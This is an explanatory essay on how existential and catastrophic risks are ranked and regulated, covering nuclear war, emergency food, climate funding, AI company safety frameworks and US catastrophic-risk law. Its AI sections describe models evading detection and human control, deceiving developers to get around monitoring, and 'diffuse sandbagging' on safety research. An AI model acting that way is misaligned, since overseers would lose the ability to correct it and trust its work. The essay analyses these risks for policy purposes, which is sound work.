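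Even researchers who predict billions of deaths from nuclear war generally don't predict extinction. One of their reasons is that there are too few warheads to destroy every city. An 800-kiloton warhead kills nearly everyone within about 2.5 kilometres, an area of 20 square kilometres. Cities cover roughly 3.5 million square kilometres, so destroying them all would take 175,000 such warheads. The world has about 12,000 warheads, and almost half of humanity lives outside cities.

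Fallout would spread further, but past tests suggest it wouldn't kill everyone either. Kattan notes that countries exploded about 500,000 kilotons of nuclear weapons above ground before 1971, compared with roughly 700,000 kilotons in the active American arsenal in 2018. The tests seriously harmed people nearby, but average exposure worldwide stayed far below natural background radiation.

Nuclear winter is a more plausible cause of extinction, but farming would probably continue in parts of the Southern Hemisphere, as Rodriguez also expected. Luke Oman, who helped develop the modern nuclear winter models, estimated a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 chance that 150 million tonnes of soot would leave nobody alive.

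80,000 Hours puts the existential risk from nuclear war at about 1 in 10,000 over the next century, and the chance that nuclear weapons kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at about 1 in 10. With eight billion people alive, the second estimate implies at least 80 million expected deaths.

Dividing the smaller probability by the larger shows that the ranking assumes only about one in 1,000 of these enormous wars would ruin humanity's long-term prospects. Ord's figures, a 5% chance of full-scale war and a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe, imply one in 50. Both ratios are guesses more about recovery and lasting political damage than about bombs. Changing the ratio from one in 1,000 to one in 50 makes nuclear war 20 times as important to somebody who cares only about the far future.

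Other estimates in the article differ even more. One is about one in two billion for extinction by 2100, and another is about 20% for existential catastrophe. The 20% estimate comes from David Denkenberger, an engineer who founded the main organisation working on food for such disasters.

The reasoning that critics object to affects priorities. The charity says nuclear war is less pressing than its highest priorities. A commenter on *nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, would judge measures against nuclear winter mainly the way GiveWell judges charities, and thinks concern for future generations favours work on AI and, to a lesser extent, biosecurity.

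But neither source concludes that mass death is minor. The charity says that nuclear war would be one of the world's most pressing problems even if it posed no existential risk. The commenter also thought the post gave too little weight to the harm a war could do to democracy and international cooperation, and to the danger that it would release stocks of biological weapons.

### Feeding people without much sunlight

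Denkenberger founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) in 2017, after writing a book with the engineer Joshua Pearce on how to feed everyone if smoke or dust blocked the sun. ALLFED researchers study "resilient foods", which people could still produce in a nuclear winter or after a huge volcanic eruption.

The plan has several stages, because stored food would run out within months and new supplies take time to build up:

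- Stocks: governments ration what is already in warehouses and shops.
- Animal feed: farmers slaughter animals they can't feed, and people eat the grain. Something similar happened in New England after the eruption of Tambora in 1815, when crops failed, farmers sold their livestock and people ate fish they had previously disliked.
- Crops: farmers plant cold-tolerant varieties nearer the equator and put up cheap greenhouses in the tropics.
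- Seaweed: coastal countries build large farms in warm seas.
- Factory food: paper mills turn plant fibre into sugar, and bacteria that live on natural gas provide protein.

Florian Jehn and colleagues (2024) estimated that seaweed farms could produce the equivalent of 45% of human food demand within 9 to 14 months of a nuclear war. People couldn't eat that much seaweed, partly because of its iodine, so much of it would be used for animal feed and biofuel. The main limit was how fast the farms could be built, which is a serious problem because the countries building them would need rope, boats and fuel while world trade was collapsing.

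Denkenberger and Pearce (2016) calculated that planning, research and development for a global food shock would cost at most $400 for each life saved on average, compared with about $5,000 for bed nets. They assumed a 1% chance each year of losing a tenth of the world's food production, and 500 million deaths if that happened. This gives five million expected deaths a year, about twice as many as tuberculosis, malaria and HIV now cause together. If such a shock were ten times less likely, the cost would rise to at most $4,000 for each life saved, still less than for bed nets. The larger doubt is whether governments would use the plans during a war or a panic.

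ALLFED also makes a case based on the far future. Denkenberger and colleagues (2022) found that spending on resilient foods was probably a better way to protect humanity's long-term prospects than spending on AI safety research. Much of this case depends on opinion. For related work on disasters that disable industry, the researchers asked the audience at a 2018 effective altruism conference how much of the future's value such a disaster would destroy and how much $30 million of preparation would help, then used the answers directly in their model.

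A person can rank disasters by their effect on the far future and still put food crises near the top. Existential-risk funders paid for some of the research on them. Open Philanthropy supported Robock and Toon's research on nuclear winter and gave about $3 million to Pennsylvania State University for research on emergency food. ALLFED relied heavily on the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who is worried about existential risk.

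That support proved fragile. In April 2025, ALLFED appealed for $800,000 and warned that it would otherwise have to cut its budget in half. It linked the shortage to a shift in funders' priorities towards AI safety. This is the best evidence for the critics' claim in any of the three fields, although it comes from an organisation seeking money. It also shows that the field, largely created by people worried about the far future, had few other donors ready to support it when they moved on.

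### Is climate change "existential"?

Climate change is already killing people and will kill many more. 80,000 Hours cites one model in which warming of 4.1°C causes 83 million extra deaths by 2100, while warming of 2.4°C causes 9 million. Current policies put the world on course for about 2.7°C of warming, down from 3.9°C a decade earlier.

The charity puts the direct risk of extinction from climate change below one in a million. Removing a one-in-a-million risk would save 8,000 expected lives among people now alive, so the case for cutting emissions for their sake depends almost entirely on the deaths climate change would cause without driving humanity extinct. For someone who also counts 10^16 future lives, removing the same risk would save ten billion expected lives, far more than 74 million. But Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is 100,000 times as large, so climate change still ranks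 near the bottom of that person's priorities.

John Halstead made the most detailed case for a low risk of extinction from climate change in *Climate Change & Longtermism* (2022), a book-length report. He modelled the direct risk in several ways and struggled to get it above 1 in 100,000 over all time. Much of his argument rests on the distant past, when mammals flourished on an Earth far hotter than anyone now expects it to become. This is good evidence that people could survive somewhere, but weaker evidence about how eight billion people would fare when they depend on trade, a few major crops and peace between nuclear-armed countries.

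In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues started from those dependencies and argued that scientists had studied the worst cases too little. They called for research on mass death, fragile societies and the ways climate change could combine with other threats, but did not claim that extinction was likely. In a later chapter, *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (2023), Kemp reports that over 60% of the IPCC authors who answered a survey expected at least 3°C of warming this century, but under 10% of the temperatures mentioned in IPCC reports were that high.

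Kemp and Ord read some of the same evidence differently. Ord saw the IPCC's narrower range for warming from doubled greenhouse gases as good news, because extreme warming had become less likely. Kemp says that a doubling would still carry an 18% chance of at least 4.5°C of warming. That seems too high, since the IPCC's likely range implies only about a one in six chance of exceeding 4°C. But Kemp is right that the range doesn't rule out 4.5°C, and that an already weak society can suffer a catastrophe with much less warming.

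Kemp's main complaint is that "Is climate change an existential threat?" is the wrong question. He thinks no single hazard is likely to cause extinction, and illustrates this with a story. By 2075 the world is 4°C warmer, and NATO is spraying particles into the sky to reflect sunlight. The spraying increases international tension, a nuclear war breaks out, and the nuclear winter disables the spraying system. A few billion people survive, but they can't restart it, and temperatures rise rapidly. They face hunger, new diseases and an altered form of smallpox, and the last of them eventually dies in New Zealand. It would be hard to say whether climate change, war, disease or famine had killed humanity.

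Kemp accuses Ord and MacAskill of answering easier questions. Ord concluded that warming wouldn't make the whole Earth uninhabitable, and MacAskill that it wouldn't make large-scale farming impossible. Neither conclusion rules out that a hungry and divided world could destroy itself. The criticism is fair, and it is also a reason to distrust any estimate as exact as one in a million.

Someone with a million dollars to give still needs to compare how much the overall danger would fall if they spent it on clean energy, arms control or vaccines. 80,000 Hours accepts that climate change could make war more likely, but thinks that people worried about war should usually work on war directly. That rule is sensible for a new donor when climate work already receives over a trillion dollars a year, but it would be a poor one for a government, which has to deal with both war and climate change.

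The case for cutting emissions doesn't depend on the answer either. Kemp cites an estimate that air pollution from fossil fuels caused about 10 million deaths in 2012. Replacing those fuels would save many lives even if the climate never changed.

### Where the money goes

The sums differ so much between fields that no single account of diverted attention could fit them all. The figures for AI and pandemics in the next table come from the current pages of the charity 80,000 Hours, including *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*. The nuclear figures date from about 2024, and the climate figure comes from a 2025 report by the Climate Policy Initiative, a research group.

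| Field | Current effort | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Fewer than 10,000 people | All work on reducing AI risks; about 1,000 of them work on aligning and controlling AI |
| Engineered pandemics | $1–2 billion a year | All funders |
| Nuclear war | About $30 million a year | Philanthropy only |
| Nuclear war | About $1 billion a year | Governments and others, adjusted for how much the spending helps |
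| Climate change | $1.9 trillion in 2023 | Public and private finance worldwide |

Existential-risk funders provide only part of these sums. 80,000 Hours estimated that philanthropists spend at least $50 million a year on preventing an AI catastrophe, more than all nuclear philanthropy. AI funding has probably grown a good deal since then.

These totals are less certain than they look. In 2024, the charity wrote that climate change received about ten times as much as biosecurity. In its current list, preventing engineered pandemics gets one 500th as much as climate change. The 2024 biosecurity figure presumably includes a lot of ordinary disease control. The nuclear figure also depends on judgement. The main American nuclear agency has a budget of about $25 billion, but nearly $20 billion of that goes on modernizing weapons. The charity guessed that governments spend $10 billion on reducing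 nuclear risk, then counted only $1 billion because most of the work concerns terrorism and the spread of weapons to new countries.

### Did the extinction ranking cause the neglect?

It is hard to believe that longtermist causes have diverted much money from climate change. They were receiving roughly $200 million a year when critics first complained about diversion, which is about 0.01% of current climate finance. Moving all of it into climate work would have made almost no difference to total funding, though it might have helped a neglected area such as the research on extreme warming that Kemp wants.

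The charity also gave reasons other than extinction risk for moving climate change down. It listed the money already available and the progress already made before it mentioned extinction. In the same update, it moved factory farming up into the top group, which a ranking based only on extinction couldn't have done, because factory farming is not an extinction risk.

Nuclear work is a closer case, because $200 million is more than six times what philanthropists spend on it. But the field's biggest loss of funding came from the MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity outside the existential-risk movement. According to Ord, MacArthur provided about 45% of philanthropic funding for nuclear security. It decided in 2020 to leave the field and spent its last money there in 2023. It had been trying to end the production of weapons-grade uranium and plutonium, and evaluators it commissioned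 saw no clear path to that goal.

Annual funding fell from around $50 million to $35 million. If MacArthur's share was 45%, its exit removed about $22 million, so other donors seem to have replaced about a third of the loss. Some of them were existential-risk funders, such as the Future of Life Institute, which gave about $4 million for research on the effects of nuclear war. Existential-risk funders could have replaced the rest but didn't, probably in part because they considered the existential risk from nuclear war low.

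In April 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on AI because it thought that machines as capable as people at most tasks might arrive within a few years. The charity says that if it ignored future generations and animals but kept that forecast, AI and biological risks would plausibly remain its top problems, because they threaten people alive today. If so, a donor who stopped caring about the far future might still choose AI over nuclear war. This is the charity's guess about its own reasoning, and it depends on a forecast that many people reject.

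The charity also writes its list for the next person choosing a career, and says the list would have to be "totally different" if everyone followed it. This is a good defence of ranking climate change last for a few thousand readers. It is a weaker defence of the rankings of nuclear war and emergency food, because a few thousand readers and a handful of donors make up much of those fields.

Published rankings and grants show that concern about extinction, neglect by other funders and excitement about AI all favored the same priorities at about the same time, but not how much each contributed or what the people who went into AI would have done otherwise. Some might have worked on arms control, and others in ordinary software jobs. Rejected grant applications would be better evidence, especially from groups like ALLFED that had few other places to apply, but funders seldom publish them.

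## Death tolls and extinction in AI risk policy

AI comes first in most rankings of extinction risk, and scientists and company leaders have signed public statements about extinction or the loss of human control. But AI laws and company safety policies rarely mention extinction, and mostly refer to a number of deaths, an amount of damage or a dangerous AI capability.

### Statements about extinction and control

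The best-known statement, a single sentence from May 2023, called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Read literally, the sentence covers only extinction. It leaves out a future in which AI keeps everyone alive but permanently powerless, which could also be an existential catastrophe. The sentence also puts extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear wars, most of which humanity would survive, so someone could sign it without accepting Bostrom's ranking.

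Later statements focus more on control. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) covered an October 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. The institute defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. More than 50,000 people soon signed the statement, according to the Center for AI Safety.

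The statement itself doesn't mention extinction, but the institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists the dangers, starting with lost jobs and disempowerment and ending with "even the possibility of human extinction". In a poll the institute released with it, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. That looks like much more support than extinction prevention received when Coleman and colleagues asked Americans to rank it against healthcare and poverty, but respondents to the institute's poll weren't asked to give anything up.

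In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that once AI automates AI research, progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing progress, since no company or country wants to slow down alone. In November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He named cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control as dangers that depend on how developers build and test their models.

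OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, goes further by proposing limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each one. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by how well a model predicts text, but it doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

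### Definitions that companies and governments use

The documents in the next table are much more specific. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the company's own policy for the most serious risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets legal requirements. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, whose current version took effect in July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework.

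California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most advanced models, and New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has a similar purpose. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* traces all three laws partly to policies that companies had already written for themselves.

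| Document | Harm or ability it covers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage or losses from a single incident |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4, 2026) | Dangerous abilities, including automating AI research and helping to make novel chemical or biological weapons |
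| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (version 3, 2025) | "Critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm; no fixed number of deaths |
| California, SB 53 (2025) | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds |
| New York, RAISE Act | As first passed in 2025, death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion of damage; later amendments brought the Act closer to California's law |
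| European Union, AI Act and code of practice | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole; no fixed number of deaths |

Even the highest of these numbers is tiny by the standards of research on global catastrophes. A "catastrophic risk" in Californian law could be a risk of something no deadlier than a bad train crash. The Global Challenges Foundation's definition requires the deaths of about a tenth of humanity, which is 16 million times California's figure.

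OpenAI uses two thresholds for different purposes. It says it set the bar high in the Preparedness Framework so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that it also works on lesser harms. The 50-death figure in its other framework comes from California's law, which also counts serious injuries. An incident that killed 40 people and badly injured another 40 would exceed California's threshold but not OpenAI's, although OpenAI's definition of severe harm can include incidents below its threshold.

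Some of these texts may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

### What a threshold does

A catastrophic-harm threshold is a level of deaths or damage at which a rule or safety policy applies. Developers use it before any harm occurs to identify which possible harms to look for. They then decide what a model would have to be able to do to cause one of those harms. This gives them a second threshold, based on the model's abilities, and they can test whether the model meets it before release.

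OpenAI's governance framework has three tiers for biological and chemical threats. A model reaches the second if it can meaningfully help people with basic technical training create a known threat. It reaches the third if it can help an expert develop a dangerous new one, or if it can complete the whole process without human intervention once connected to laboratory equipment.

OpenAI begins with tests that it can run cheaply and often. A low score can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has it, so experts may then investigate by hand. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having a dangerous ability because the company couldn't show otherwise. If the remaining risk is too high, its policy is to withhold the model until it has added more safeguards.

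OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that in September 2026 the company decided its Astra model met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The Preparedness Framework therefore required OpenAI to have stronger safeguards. This requirement did not depend on anyone having died or on a prediction of how many people might.

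Companies can also change what a threshold commits them to. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously promised to release nothing above "medium risk". Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Its 2026 rewrite relies more on published safety goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic (2026) later clarified that it remained free to pause even when the policy didn't require it, which is a weaker promise than the original commitment to pause.

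Legal thresholds mostly determine what developers must publish and report. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The European law requires developers to report some incidents that cause a single death.

### Three cases

Suppose criminals use an AI model to shut down hospital computers, and 200 patients die. In a second case, terrorists use a model to design a virus that kills 50 million people. In a third, governments and companies gradually hand their decisions to AI systems until people can no longer take them back, but nobody dies at first.

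| Document | Cyberattack kills 200 | Pandemic kills 50 million | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Below the stated number of deaths, but the cyber thresholds may apply | Yes | Only if the model has an ability the company tracks, such as self-improvement |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes if a model evades control; unclear if people give control away |
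| Anthropic | Not through the two thresholds listed above | Yes, if the model can help make such a weapon | Partly, through its threshold for automated AI research |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, if the model has reached the cyber threshold | Yes, if the model has reached the biological threshold | Yes if a model undermines its operators; otherwise unclear |
| California | Only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight | Yes, if the model gives expert-level help | Not as a catastrophic risk until it could cause enough deaths or damage in one incident |
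| European Union | Yes | Yes | Yes in principle, since loss of control is a named risk |

New York's law would probably give much the same answers as California's.

The hospital attack kills four times as many people as California's threshold requires, but it falls outside the state's definition because the criminals direct every step. The definition covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. The threshold also applies to each incident separately, so ten attacks that each killed 20 patients would not meet it, even though the total would be the same.

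Every document in the table covers the pandemic if the model contributed enough to it. The death toll is a million times California's threshold, but the excess doesn't affect whether the law applies. Someone who ranked disasters only by extinction might give this one a low priority, because it kills about 0.6% of humanity and would probably leave the long-term future intact. They would still want to stop terrorists from using AI to design viruses, since the next virus might be worse.

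The third case, permanent disempowerment, could do the most lasting damage, and rules based on deaths are least suited to it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* distinguishes it from extinction and irreversible collapse, and it need not begin with an acute disaster. People transfer important decisions to AI, lose the ability to make those decisions themselves, and finally lose any realistic way to regain it. Handing over decisions is not in itself an existential catastrophe, because people may keep the power to replace the systems or change the arrangement. But a law that applied only once the loss was shown to be permanent would come too late to help.

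California lists a model's evasion of its developer's control as dangerous conduct, but counts it as a catastrophic risk only if it threatens more than 50 people or $1 billion of property in one incident. Developers must report some warning signs earlier, such as a model deceiving them outside a test to get around their monitoring, if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

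OpenAI's governance framework has a separate category for loss of control, which covers being unable to direct, modify or shut down a model. Its middle tier describes a model that can reliably avoid detection in several kinds of test. Its highest tier describes a model that outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and can avoid human control without being reliably detected. These tiers suit a model that escapes or lies, but they would not cover a situation in which every system did exactly what its owner asked while people became unable to manage without these systems.

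OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI gets ahead of people comes closer to addressing this problem, because it concerns the balance between people and machines rather than a particular accident. But the proposal has no agreed limit to enforce, while California already has a law.

### How a low threshold can cover extinction

California's law covers events that kill more than 50 people and sets no upper limit. A developer that must look for ways its model could help create a biological weapon therefore has to consider a virus that might kill everyone, even though the law doesn't mention extinction. Many of the safeguards are also the same whatever the death toll. For example, a model can refuse to help design a virus whether it would kill a thousand people or everyone.

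A low threshold is also easier to agree on. People who think AI could end humanity and people who think that idea is science fiction can both support a law against attacks that kill 50 people. Shulman and Thornley make a similar argument for basing government spending on the lives of people alive today. Small incidents are more common than large ones, so a low threshold gives regulators more chances to learn which safeguards fail.

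It doesn't tell a company how to divide its effort among the risks above the line, however. Suppose that a safety team can do one of two things:

- halve a 10% chance of an attack that would kill 200 people, which saves 10 expected lives
- reduce the chance of extinction from 0.01% to 0.009%, which saves 80,000 expected lives

Both dangers are "catastrophic" under California's definition. The second project saves 8,000 times as many expected lives, even counting only people now alive. A company that treated the law as a checklist might choose the first project because its success would be easier to show.

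Meeting legal requirements may not be enough to make AI acceptably safe. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, published a template safety framework drawn mainly from the European code and partly from California's law, but warned that it didn't believe the template would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

### Do these rules favour harms that are easy to measure?

Critics can point to OpenAI's criteria for deciding which risks to track. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A slow loss of control might qualify as irreversible, but nobody knows how to measure it well. Researchers can already test whether a model finds security flaws, but a change in who makes a country's decisions might take decades and have many causes.

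OpenAI's treatment of manipulation supports the criticism. Fortune reported that the company decided in 2025 to address such risks mainly by restricting political uses of its products and monitoring for violations after release. Its 2026 governance framework, written partly to comply with the European code, covers harmful manipulation again. But the company calls its approach exploratory and does not define danger levels for manipulation, as it does for cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except those for AI that improves itself.

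Favouring measurable dangers makes practical sense because companies' promises about them are easier to check. A regulator could not easily disprove a company's claim that it takes human control seriously, but if the company promises to test whether a model can help a novice make a known biological weapon, outsiders can ask to see the results. A vague rule about the future of humanity might also let officials block any product they disliked.

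A rule can be enforceable without being based on a death toll. Anthropic's threshold for AI research depends on how much AI speeds up progress. In one version, AI would have to compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that this meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' output, and it has since updated the threshold again. Such a measure can give warning of a loss of control long before anyone is hurt.

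A threshold can still be hard to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed an earlier research threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and depended too much on subjective judgement. The company still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. This was sensible, because it makes the company explain the risk even when it can't tell whether the model has crossed the threshold.

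The European approach avoids some of these problems by naming loss of control and manipulation as risks in their own right. But the phrase "society as a whole" is so broad that its effect depends heavily on how officials interpret it.

### Judging the risk of "catastrophic harm"

Part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk of a catastrophe caused by misalignment, which means that a model pursues goals or behaves in ways its developer didn't intend. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows about is unlikely to do much harm, and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely to affect a model's behaviour everywhere. It also argues that safeguards would probably limit the damage if some of these claims are wrong.

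Anthropic treats reversible and irreversible threats separately, which a count of deaths wouldn't do. Its report also covers at least one slow kind of harm, "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model does slightly worse work than it could across many tasks. If those tasks were safety research, no single lapse would look like a catastrophe, but together the lapses might leave people badly prepared for more dangerous models.

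An argument in layers can make a risk look smaller than it is. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model has a 5% chance of being severely misaligned, a 10% chance of having the abilities to cause a catastrophe and a 20% chance of getting past the safeguards. If these are independent, the risk is

0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.1%

But a model that is misaligned and very capable may also be good at hiding it. If such a model gets past the safeguards 80% of the time, the risk is four times as high. All the layers depend partly on whether the company's tests reveal what its models can really do.

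How long a safety verdict stays valid depends on which layer does most to keep the risk low. If models are safe because they can't yet do enough damage, each improvement in their abilities makes them less safe, so last year's verdict is a poor guide to next year's models. A verdict based on working safeguards might stay valid longer. Setting the threshold at 50 deaths or 5,000 wouldn't change this, because the main uncertainty is about the models, not about how many deaths should count as a catastrophe.

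### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Critics of the 2023 statement worried that talk of extinction would distract from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination and misinformation. The Center for AI Safety's director, Dan Hendrycks, said at the time that governments and companies should address both.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the worry in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits, then said how much various AI risks concerned them.

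Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which people have a fixed amount of concern, so worrying more about one danger leaves less for others. Participants were also much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential risks.

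It is weaker evidence about policy. A person can worry about two things at once, but a legislative committee can't spend the same afternoon on both superintelligence and biased hiring software, and a funder can't give the same dollar to both. Reading a few headlines is also very different from hearing the same warnings for years. To find out whether extinction has crowded out other subjects in politics, researchers would need to study how legislators and funders divide their time and money.

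## Catastrophic and existential risk in law and government

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, an American law on disaster planning, mentions extinction, unlike most AI laws. It defines existential risk and global catastrophic risk separately and requires officials to assess both. Britain scores disasters on a scale whose worst class covers anything above 1,000 deaths, and the United Nations has adopted the broader term "complex global shocks".

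### The American Act

Title 6 of the U.S. Code, which covers domestic security, defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human ..." and global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to significantly harm or set back civilization worldwide. Bostrom would count a permanent world dictatorship, or a collapse from which civilization never recovered, as an existential catastrophe, but American law places both in the broader category of global catastrophic risk.

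The Act also sets a much lower bar for a "catastrophic incident", which it defines as any disaster that causes extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption, or mass evacuations, "in an area". A very large hurricane could qualify.

Officials have to assess the larger risks and plan for the smaller incidents. The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) must coordinate a report to Congress. The first was due within a year, and later reports are due every ten years. Each must estimate the total global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences, and list possible threats, however unlikely.

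For catastrophic incidents, the Secretary must add an annex to each of the federal plans that explain how agencies work together in an emergency. The annex has to show how the government would meet people's basic needs under some grim assumptions, which the U.S. Code lists:

- the disaster has destroyed or disabled critical infrastructure at several levels
- state and local governments are in equal trouble or largely unable to function
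- the emergency is too big for the ordinary disaster laws
- the armed forces are fighting elsewhere or can't help much for some other reason

FEMA must test the strategy in an exercise within a year of adding the annex, and Congress must receive a report within a year of the exercise.

Planning relief for disasters that leave survivors makes sense, since extinction would leave nobody to help. But the Act also doesn't require anyone to prevent extinction, and it gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports. The original bill would have gone further by requiring the President to set up a committee of agencies to deal with these risks, according to a summary in ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022).

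### RAND's assessment

Homeland Security and FEMA gave the job to a research centre that RAND, an American policy institute, runs for the government. The centre produced a long report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, by Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024). RAND announced it in a newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), on October 31, about ten months after the report was due to Congress.

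The assessment covers six hazards.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence | Next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Very little | Probably rising, but by an unknown amount |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones | Rising |
| Pandemics | Human behaviour is making them more likely | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for accidents or engineered diseases | Rising |
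| Climate change | Warming of 2°C is likely; over 4°C is put below 1% | Strong for the near term, weaker for later decades | Rising |
| Asteroids and comets | An object 3 km wide hits about once in 10 million years | Geological record and observations of nearby objects | Steady or falling |
| Supervolcanoes | About one supereruption in 15,000 years | Clear that they happen, limited on timing and global effects | Steady |

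Willis and colleagues concluded that global catastrophic risk has grown in recent years and will probably keep growing. They reviewed published research and built no new models. They described how each disaster might unfold and considered four kinds of consequence: deaths, damage to ecosystems, breakdown of economies and governments, and loss of human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. The scale for deaths runs up to "billions or more". For the other three, they also considered how far the damage would spread and whether it would last for centuries. A disaster that killed few people but wrecked governments everywhere could therefore count as a catastrophe.

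The researchers chose not to make probabilities central. They thought the evidence was too thin for some hazards, and the hazards so different that a single comparison would hide more than it revealed. This worry is reasonable, because adding a fairly solid estimate for asteroids to a guess about AI would give a total that was nearly all guess. But Congress had asked for an estimate of the total risk, and the researchers left this out of their list of tasks. A legislator could learn a lot from the assessment about how these dangers arise, but much less about whether to spend $1 billion or $100 billion on them.

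The assessment's researchers had medium confidence in current knowledge of how humanity recovers from catastrophes, and low confidence in current knowledge of recovery after civilization collapses. Low confidence means that the present view could easily change, not that recovery is unlikely. Bostrom's ranking depends on survivors nearly always recovering, and this official review found no firm support for that premise.

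A rate of one supereruption every 15,000 years implies a chance of about 0.7% per century, while Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a supervolcano over a century at one in 10,000. Together, these imply that about one supereruption in 67 would ruin humanity's long-term prospects. Geologists can improve the estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt, but the one-in-67 figure is mostly a judgement about famine, politics and rebuilding.

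#### Staying neutral about future people

Willis and colleagues tried to write an assessment that people with different moral views could use. They explain the utilitarian case, which considers the perhaps 80 trillion people who could still be born. They also present the political scientist Joseph Nye's objection that this creates a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one", and repeat Bostrom and Cirkovic's warning that it would be "perverse" if studying possible catastrophes drew attention away from actual ones. They therefore look for measures that both sides would support, such as helping communities withstand both ordinary and extreme disasters.

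This is a good way to write a report for an agency that serves everyone, but it doesn't help when the two aims conflict, as they do in the case of a sealed refuge for 150 people.

Even a neutral method can favour some hazards over others. The assessment recommends planning for risks with adequate evidence and doing more research on the rest. It places AI with the wrong goals and deliberately released diseases among the hazards with the weakest evidence, yet these closely match the top two dangers on Ord's list. A government that followed only this advice would write plans for volcanoes and commission studies of AI. Willis and colleagues partly guard against this by also recommending adaptable plans where research will never remove the uncertainty. But their table of possible measures lists no response or recovery measures for AI, because they thought the ways it could go wrong were too uncertain.

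### What happened to the American plans

The duty to write the annex was still law in September 2026, according to a summary of the U.S. Code's *Enhanced Catastrophic Incident Annex*. There is no good public evidence that FEMA has written the annex or held the exercise. It may still have done either, since it keeps some of the plans that the annex would supplement off its public website.

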